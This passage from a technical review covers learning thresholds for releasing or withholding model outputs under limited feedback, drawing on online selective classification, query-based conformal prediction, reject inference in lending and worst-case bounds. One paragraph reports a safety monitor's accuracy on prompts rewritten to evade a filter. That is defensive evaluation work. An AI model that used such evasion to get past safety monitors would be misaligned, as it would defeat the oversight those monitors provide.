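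With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold is never higher than the ideal one, and regret grows roughly as √T. This lenient start suits a gate if early mistakes do little harm. But Ge and colleagues assume that all searches come from one unchanging distribution. If the right documents later scored lower, a threshold that can only rise would stay too high.

### Truth after withholding

The reverse kind of feedback occurs in systems that pass difficult cases to something more reliable. A smart speaker may classify most sounds itself and send the rest to a large model on a server. The server's answers give the true labels for the sounds it receives, but nobody checks the others. A release gate gets the same kind of feedback if experts review everything it withholds and users never respond to what it releases.

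*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) counts a learner's mistakes separately from its excess abstentions. The excess is measured against the rule, among N candidates, that would have abstained least often while making no mistakes.

The basic algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules with no known mistakes. If all the rules on the list give the same answer for a case, the algorithm gives that answer. If they disagree, then with a small probability p it abstains, learns the correct answer, and deletes every rule that would have been wrong. Otherwise it gives one of the rules' answers.

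Abstaining at random with probability p adds at most about pT extra abstentions over T cases. Each bad rule leads to only about 1/p mistakes before a random check exposes it, so a smaller p reduces extra abstentions but allows more mistakes. For any μ between 0 and 1, the algorithm can keep mistakes to about T^μ and extra abstentions to about T^(1−μ), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of rules. Over a million cases, that could be 1,000 of each, or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra abstentions.

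Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on both counts in terms of T. Suppose one kind of case is safe in one possible world and goes wrong one time in a thousand in another. The learner must abstain on such cases about a thousand times to tell the two worlds apart. If it abstains much less often, it risks repeating that mistake for the rest of the run.

The error-free comparison is too demanding for most release gates. In the running example, 20 of the 2,000 outputs in the top band are wrong. A threshold with no mistakes would have to lie above the highest-scoring of these. If the wrong outputs are scattered evenly through the band, only about 94 of the 10,000 outputs in the batch would score higher. Gangrade and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments on photographs and gas-sensor readings, where none of the 600 candidate rules was error-free. They allowed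 each rule a small error rate before deleting it. This worked well in practice, with few or no extra abstentions, but their theorems do not cover it.

### Truth only on request

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the most restrictive case. In each round, its algorithm, OCPQ, either issues a prediction set or queries the true label. It cannot do both, so it receives no feedback on whether a set it issued contained the true label.

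OCPQ builds each set from a classifier's probabilities. With a threshold m, the set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest. An m of 0 leaves only the most likely label, and an m of 1 includes every label. A set that contains the true label gets a reward of 1 − m(1 − β), which is larger when m is smaller. A set that misses the true label gets 0, and so does a query. A higher β, which lies between 0 and 1, favours larger, safer sets.

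The algorithm makes a query with a fixed probability ε. Once it has seen the true label, it can work out the reward r that each threshold would have earned. It keeps a running total for each threshold and adds

1 − (1 − r)/ε after a query

1 after any other round

If ε is 0.01 and a threshold's reward would have been 0.95, a query adds 1 − 0.05/0.01 = −4 to that threshold's total, and a round without a query adds 1. The average addition is 0.01 · (−4) + 0.99 · 1 = 0.95, the true reward, so the totals are right on average even though 99% of rounds give no feedback. In rounds without a query, OCPQ draws a threshold with probability proportional to exp(η · total). Adding 1 to every total leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only queries affect which thresholds OCPQ tends to choose.

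More queries give better estimates but use up rounds in which the algorithm could have made predictions. Skalse and colleagues balance the two by setting ε to T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, that is 1%, or about 10,000 queries. The expected regret over K thresholds is then at most

T^(2/3) · (2√(ln K) + 1)

and the expected share of rounds with a set that contains the true label is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3)

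This share is also called coverage, but it is unrelated to the number of outputs a gate releases. With 32 thresholds, the guaranteed share is 22 percentage points below β after 10,000 rounds and 4.7 points below after a million. No algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) growth in this setting, and choosing queries adaptively does not help in the worst case.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ as a safety monitor that labels each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts. It was 78.5% accurate on new ordinary prompts but 59.1% accurate on prompts rewritten to evade a filter. On the rewritten prompts, with β at 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ's sets contained 2.99 labels on average and included the right label in 72.1% of rounds. With eight thresholds, the sets included the right label in 77.6% of rounds but contained 5.75 labels on average.

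A method that received the true label after every prediction needed smaller sets than OCPQ for the same success rate, though the gap was modest considering that OCPQ queried only about 5% of the prompts.

A random audit is slightly less restrictive than this setting, because the gate can still release or withhold an output while an expert checks it privately. But the estimator also works for a release threshold if the team replaces the reward with its own payoffs, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

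### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Method | When the truth appears | Streams covered | Guarantee over T rounds, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExAUL, by Lee and colleagues | After every release | Any, including one that reacts to earlier decisions | Selective risk exceeds α by about 1/√T if the gate keeps releasing |
| Prediction sets, by Ge and colleagues | If the set contains it | Independent cases from one fixed distribution | Regret of about √T |
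| Selective classification, by Gangrade and colleagues | After every abstention | Any, including one that reacts to earlier decisions | About T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions |
| OCPQ, by Skalse and colleagues | Only after a query | Any, if fixed in advance | Regret of about T^(2/3) |

Skalse and colleagues also describe a newer semi-bandit method, by Yang, Kim and Park, whose regret grows more slowly than T even without a fixed distribution.

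In the running example, over a million outputs, the best threshold earns 390,000 points and the current strict gate earns 340,000. With six thresholds to choose from, ExAUL's bound guarantees roughly 350,000 points with 95% probability, slightly more than the current gate earns. OCPQ's bound guarantees only about 206,000 on average, if each query loses as many points as a wrong release. Both algorithms would probably do much better, since the bounds allow for the worst possible stream. If the rates of correct outputs are stable, about 400 audits of the 85% band would usually identify the best threshold much sooner.

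### Missing, false and noisy feedback

ExAUL needs a response to every release, but most users never press a button. Suppose the operator sets α to 5%, the software counts silence as approval, and, as in the earlier example, a quarter of wrong releases lead to a complaint. The 85% band would appear to be wrong only 3.75% of the time, so ExAUL would learn to release it. The true selective risk would be 7.0%, but the risk estimated from feedback would be 1.75%. Discarding the silent rounds is no better if mainly dissatisfied users respond, because the algorithm would learn to withhold everything.

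Intermittent feedback is less of a problem if its arrival doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. Skalse and colleagues mention a method by Wang, Zecchin and Simeone for this kind of feedback, where outside circumstances determine the chance of a response. A team could collect such feedback by asking a random sample of users or having experts check a random sample of releases.

Dishonest feedback is harder to deal with. ExAUL's guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the questions, but it assumes the feedback is truthful. If users approved everything, the measured risk would be zero and the algorithm would learn to release every answer. False complaints would have the opposite effect, even if they were rare. With α at 5%, if users reject 5% of correct answers, even the top band appears to be wrong 5.95% of the time, and the algorithm would learn to withhold all five bands.

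Lee and colleagues tested random errors by flipping some of the responses to the search questions, with α at 20%. Flipping up to 10% of the responses raised selective risk to at most 20.8%, and flipping 20% raised it to at most 22.9%.

Marking a fifth of GPT-5.4's correct answers as wrong also raised selective risk, from 18.1% to 22.4%, even though harsher feedback should make a gate stricter. The likely reason is that 44.5% of the model's answers shared the highest possible score. Of those, 14.8% were wrong, and the false complaints would have raised their apparent error rate to about 32%, well above the target. No threshold below 1 could separate the correct answers in this group from the wrong ones, so the algorithm would have moved towards withholding everything. Selective risk would then depend heavily on the answers it had released while still learning.

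Expert labels can be wrong too. The basic algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues is especially sensitive to such errors because it permanently deletes a rule after one observed mistake, so a single wrong label can remove the best rule. OCPQ never deletes a threshold, but it counts each label 1/ε times, so in a run of a million rounds one wrong label counts a hundred times.

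## Inferring labels for withheld outputs that nobody checked

A team that inherits an old log may have no checks of outputs below the threshold and no way to get them. It can still try to infer the missing labels, but every method needs something beyond the log, such as a second decision-maker, another check or an assumption, and the inferred labels are only as reliable as that addition. Some methods add only the gate's own decision, which makes the labels circular again.

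In a few fields, people can still observe the outcomes of cases they rejected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a program that trades crypto tokens. A token that the program declines continues to trade, so anyone can follow its price. Lenders can't observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid, so they have spent decades trying to infer it.

### Reject inference in lending

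Reject inference means guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding them to the data. The simplest version is extrapolation, in which the lender fits a model to accepted applicants and uses its predictions as labels for the rest.

Inferred labels usually add nothing if they are probabilities. A logistic regression fitted to the accepted applicants already has the lowest possible loss on them. It also has the lowest possible loss on rejected applicants labelled with its own predictions. Refitting on both groups therefore returns the same model, but the larger sample makes it look better supported.

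Yes-or-no labels do change the model, but they treat a guess as certain. In hard cut-off augmentation, the lender labels each rejected applicant good or bad depending on whether the prediction is above or below a cut-off. With a cut-off at 80%, the straight line fitted earlier to the running example's released bands would label all 2,000 outputs in the next band "correct", while the logistic curve would label them all "incorrect". If the team used the gate's own score and threshold for this step, every withheld output would be labelled "incorrect", which would bring back the decision labels. Counting all rejected applicants as bad has the same effect.

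Parcelling is more flexible. The lender sorts rejected applicants into score bands and labels a random share of each band as bad. An analyst chooses the shares, so the outside information is the analyst's opinion.

Self-learning repeats the labelling. A model labels the rejected applicants it is most confident about, trains on them, and labels more. Early mistakes can spread, because the model is often overconfident about applicants unlike any it has seen. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a cautious version, called bias-aware self-learning:

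1. Remove the rejected applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, since predictions for them are unreliable, and those who resemble them most, since they add little.
2. Score a random sample of the remainder with a logistic regression, and label only the applicants with the highest and lowest scores, marking more as bad than as good.
3. Train a stronger model on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
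4. Repeat until the model's estimated performance stops improving.

The second step reintroduces the lender's past decisions by marking more applicants as bad because the lender rejected them. But the method assumes only that the old scorecard was better than chance, which is much weaker than assuming that every rejection was right.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved applicants, whose true outcomes they knew. The last column gives the average share of bad loans if a lender accepted the 20 to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

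| Treatment of rejected applicants | What it adds | AUROC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | nothing | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all as bad | the lender's own decision | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit-bureau score | another organisation's score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | the model's own extrapolation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | assumed default rates | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | an assumed surplus of bad risks | 0.817 | 22.1% |

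Using the lender's own rejections as labels did by far the most damage. The credit-bureau scores did not help either, so real information from outside the system is not enough by itself. Of the nine corrections that Kozodoi and colleagues tried, only four ranked better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Their own method ranked best, but it lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points, at a single lender. In simulations, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to missing outcomes, and it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

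They had more success estimating how good a scorecard is. Their Bayesian evaluation uses the default probabilities from an old scorecard to draw random labels for the rejected applicants, then averages the results over many draws. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the estimated AUROC fell from 0.123 to 0.011.

This is a striking improvement, but the evaluation uses the old scorecard's scores as soft labels for the rejected applicants, so a new scorecard rates highest on them if it ranks them as the old one did. The method probably worked because Monedo's old scores were informative about rejected applicants too. If a gate's score misjudges the outputs it withholds, the same evaluation would favour a replacement with the same fault.

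Two other recent papers are more pessimistic about reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. A 2013 study had applied a statistical correction for the missing outcomes. One of the researchers behind that study now concludes that the data do not determine the quantity the correction was meant to adjust for.

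The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall collapses. Similarly, the gate tuned for recall on decision labels made fewer wrong releases but withheld more and more correct outputs. Scarone and Baeza-Yates recommend approving some applicants the lender would otherwise reject. In their experiments on three datasets, approving 2 to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

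### Decision-makers who disagree

If several people decide similar cases, one of them may approve a case that a stricter one would have refused. The outcomes of such approved cases can stand in for the unobserved outcomes of similar cases that the stricter person refused.

Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to a strict or a lenient loan officer. Among applicants with identical records, the strict officer approves 50%, and the lenient officer approves the same kinds of applicant plus another 30% of the group, for a total of 80%. Of the applicants sent to the strict officer, 47% get a loan and repay it, compared with 68% of those sent to the lenient one. The additional 30% of applicants account for this difference of 21 percentage points, so applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve repay 70% of the time.

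Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when this figure holds for everyone with the same record. Let D be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, Y be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and Z be a number that identifies the decision-maker. Their identification result is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(D · Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov is the covariance among cases with recorded facts X. With two officers, the formula reduces to the calculation above, (68 − 47)/(80 − 50) = 70%. It requires that:

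- the decision-makers differ in how often they approve such cases
- among cases with the same record, the assignment is unrelated to hidden facts and to the outcome, as it is if a random draw decides
- the choice of decision-maker affects only whether the outcome becomes visible, not the outcome itself
- every kind of case has some chance of approval
- the extra chance of approval that a case gets from a more lenient decision-maker is uncorrelated with its chance of a good outcome.

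The last condition is the hardest to meet. Officers may notice things that aren't in the record, so the applicants whom both refuse could be worse risks than the rest. If those applicants make up 20% of the total and would repay 40% of the time, the true repayment rate for the whole group is 47 + 21 + 8 = 76%, not 70%.

Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the condition holds. The record may contain everything that predicts the outcome. The hidden facts that affect decisions may be independent of those that affect outcomes. Or the hidden facts may add the same amount to every decision-maker's chance of approving. They consider such restrictions too strong for many real settings, and prove that the formula is correct only if the condition holds.

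Without that condition, the data still give a range. The lenient officer's approvals show that at least 68% of the applicants would repay. The upper limit is 88%, because the 20% whom that officer rejected could all be good. With more decision-makers, the method takes the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Training on the ranges gave more accurate classifiers than training on the visible outcomes alone, and the advantage grew as hidden facts had more influence on approvals. Training on the ranges also beat the exact formula where the formula's conditions held, perhaps because a ratio of two estimated covariances is unstable. Because the officers were simulated, the test cannot show how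 often real officers meet those conditions.

### Gate versions as decision-makers

A team can create the same structure by running two gate versions in parallel and randomly assigning each output to one of them. If the versions use the same score and differ only in their threshold, they use no hidden information, so the hardest condition to meet holds automatically.

Suppose half the traffic in the running example goes to a version that releases three bands. It releases about 1,000 outputs from the 85% band, of which about 850 are correct, so the formula gives 85%. This amounts to releasing outputs from that band at random with a probability of one half. The split provides no information about the 70% and 50% bands, because both versions withhold everything there and the formula becomes 0/0.

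Many rollouts would not qualify. If the team tries the new version on its easiest customers first, the two versions handle different questions. If it replaces one version with the other, it can't separate the effect of the new threshold from that of any change in the questions over time. A new version may also come with a new language model, so that the old and new gates judge different answers. And users refused by the strict version may try again until they reach the lenient one.

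Versions that score outputs differently can reveal more about withheld outputs than versions that differ only in their thresholds, because one may release outputs that another ranks near the bottom. Outputs that every version withholds remain unlabelled.

### Expert agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in 2018 that where experts consistently screen out a case, their judgment could serve as the missing label. But consistency is hard to measure if only one expert sees each case and cases are not assigned randomly. For example, a call worker on the night shift may get different kinds of calls than a colleague on the day shift.

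In 2021, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a way around this. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then use influence functions to estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions affect a given prediction. If the model is confident and its confidence rests on many experts, they infer that the experts agree and use the experts' judgment as the label. Otherwise, they use the observed outcome. In the child-welfare data, the recorded outcome was placement outside the home, which did not fully capture some cases that call workers treated as high-risk. The method significantly improved precision for those cases.

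The outside information is the experts' knowledge, and the method assumes that experts agree because of that knowledge and not because they share an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the observed data alone cannot confirm this assumption. They suggest comparing decisions across demographic groups, which can give reason to suspect a shared error but does not establish whether there is one.

For a gate, the method would need independent reviews of withheld outputs, since a lack of overrides is not agreement.

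### Expectation-maximisation pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's guess used as a label. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, use such guesses for patients who never had a diagnostic test. Hospital datasets often give these patients the decision label "healthy". This does the most harm to groups whom doctors test less often than they should.

Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to the completed data:

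1. Train a model on the tested patients to predict illness.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test, t̂.
3. Keep the known test results, and give each untested patient the first model's current probability of illness.
4. Refit the first model to these labels, with an extra term in the loss.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the predictions settle.

For a patient with label q and new prediction ŷ, the loss in the fourth step is

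L(q, ŷ) + q · L(recorded label, ŷ · t̂)

where L is log loss. An untested patient's recorded label is "healthy", so the extra term pushes the prediction down, and it pushes harder if such patients usually get tested. Take one untested patient with a pseudo-label of 50%, and ignore all the others. One refit lowers the prediction to about 42% if the chance of a test was 50%, and to about 35% if it was 90%. If the chance was zero, the prediction stays at 50%.

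Chang and Wiens thus deliberately use the decision not to test as a partial label, to offset models' tendency to overestimate illness in groups that get many tests. They add the causal assumption that group membership affects who gets a test but not who is ill once the model knows the patient's other characteristics.

In the main simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but its worst result across the simulated settings was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest median difference in performance between the two groups.

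Chang and Wiens then used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had actually been tested for sepsis, and hid results according to simulated testing policies. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller difference between groups, though one of those ranked patients worse than chance.

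The method helped little when doctors tested very few patients, because no method reduced the bias well, or when they tested most patients, because training on the tested ones was enough. Chang and Wiens also state that the method cannot learn anything where the chance of a test is zero. Outputs below a fixed threshold have no chance of release, so the extra term disappears and each withheld output keeps the label the model extrapolated from the released ones.

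### Several imperfect checks and no reference

A team that can still run automatic checks on the withheld outputs may be able to estimate their accuracy without any true labels. Latent-class estimation does this by assuming that each output belongs to a hidden class, correct or wrong, and that this class explains all the agreement among the checks.

Suppose each check is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, and the checks make their mistakes independently. If two checks have accuracies a and b, then

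2 · (share of outputs on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) · (2b − 1)

Three checks give three such equations with three unknown accuracies. Suppose checks A and B agree on 74% of the outputs in a withheld band, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

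A passes 78% of the outputs. If a share p of the band is correct, A should pass 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so the team can work out that the true rate p is 85% without checking any output against the truth.

It did have to assume that the checks are right more often than wrong, because checks with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30%, applied to a band in which 15% of outputs are correct, would produce the same verdicts.

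Dawid and Skene's 1979 method allows each check to have one error rate on correct cases and another on wrong ones. It starts from rough labels such as majority votes, estimates each check's error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two checks are enough to estimate the error rates if the team applies them to two groups of cases with different shares of correct ones. This gives six independent frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. Two score bands could serve as the groups, but only if each check is equally accurate in both, which is doubtful if low-scoring outputs are harder to judge.

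All of these methods fail when checks share errors. Suppose checks A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, and A and B are similar language models that err together on 15% of outputs and separately on only 5% each. A and B agree on 90% of outputs, and each agrees with C on 68%. The calculation then estimates that A and B are 95% accurate and that 73% of the band is correct, when the true figure is 85%, so the team would keep the band closed.

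Dawid and Skene's more flexible model also gives 73%. It reproduces every pattern of verdicts exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right. It also estimates that C, the only independent check, catches 48% of the wrong outputs, when C actually catches 80%.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the checks are perfect except that two thirds of the wrong outputs pass every check. Latent-class estimation will then count those outputs as correct, and the 70% band will appear to be 90% correct. Since even leading language models from different companies share many errors, a panel of model judges is poorly suited to this method unless the team can test it on some cases with known answers.

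### The widest possible range

A team that distrusts all these assumptions can calculate what the data imply without them. Let O be 1 if the outcome of a case is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Among cases with features x, the share that is correct is

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1, O = 1 | x) + P(Y = 1 | x, O = 0) · P(O = 0 | x)

The data contain every term on the right except P(Y = 1 | x, O = 0), the share of hidden cases that are correct, which could be anything from 0 to 1. P(Y = 1 | x) therefore lies between P(Y = 1, O = 1 | x) and P(Y = 1, O = 1 | x) + P(O = 0 | x), a range as wide as the share of cases that are hidden. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

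In the running example, 60% of outcomes are hidden, so the share of all outputs that are correct has a 60-point range, from 38.8% to 98.8%. The gate's error rate, which counts wrong releases and wrongly withheld outputs, lies between 1.2% and 61.2%. Assuming that no withheld band is better than the 95% band above it would lower the upper limit on correct outputs by only three points, to 95.8%, and leave the lower limit unchanged.

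Real loan data can be even less informative. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. LendingClub funded 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans (16.2%) defaulted. If all applicants had received a loan, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%.

Comparing two gates by their separate ranges wastes information, because the missing labels are the same for both. If the gate also released the 85% band, its error rate would again lie between 1.2% and 61.2%, so the ranges don't distinguish the two gates. But the gates make different decisions on only 2,000 outputs, so the difference between their error rates must lie between −20 and +20 percentage points. That is a third as wide as the range of −60 to +60 implied by the separate ranges, though it still doesn't show which gate is better.

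### Decision labels as a worst case

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an existing algorithm could be the best available in some respect, or whether an alternative beats it whatever the missing labels are. They use the fact that both algorithms face the same missing labels.

To find out, they fill in each missing label with the existing algorithm's own decision. Wherever an alternative disagrees with the existing algorithm on one of these outputs, one of the two must be wrong, and with these labels it is always the alternative. The labels are useless as an estimate of the truth, but they are the worst case for the alternative. If it still makes fewer errors than the existing algorithm, it must be better for every possible set of missing labels.

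For example, suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 similar applicants, and 600 of those approved repaid. A scoring algorithm would have refused all 1,000. If its decisions are used as labels for the 300 applicants the officers refused, all 300 count as bad. Refusing everyone is then wrong 600 times, and accepting everyone is wrong 400 times. These labels are the worst case for accepting everyone, so accepting everyone makes fewer errors whatever the 300 would have done.

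Liu and colleagues extend this to two groups of people. They compare algorithms by the error rate in each group and by the gap between the groups' shares of favourable decisions. If the worst-case labels show that the existing algorithm is inefficient, their method constructs a single alternative that, whatever the missing labels are, lowers both error rates by a guaranteed amount without widening the gap. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its empirical applications are not finished.

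A gate that produced its own log cannot benefit in the same way. It withheld the whole 85% band, so the worst-case labels mark all 2,000 outputs as incorrect, and releasing them appears to add 2,000 errors. No threshold below the current one can pass such a test. The theorem covers only groups of cases for which the data contain both good and bad outcomes, which excludes every withheld band.

If some outputs in the band had labels and 85% of those outputs were correct, the worst-case comparison would show that releasing the band was certain to reduce the number of errors only if more than 59% of its outputs were labeled. Under the operator's payoffs, that share would have to exceed 94%, the same as when a team copies the gate's decision wherever nobody reviewed the output.
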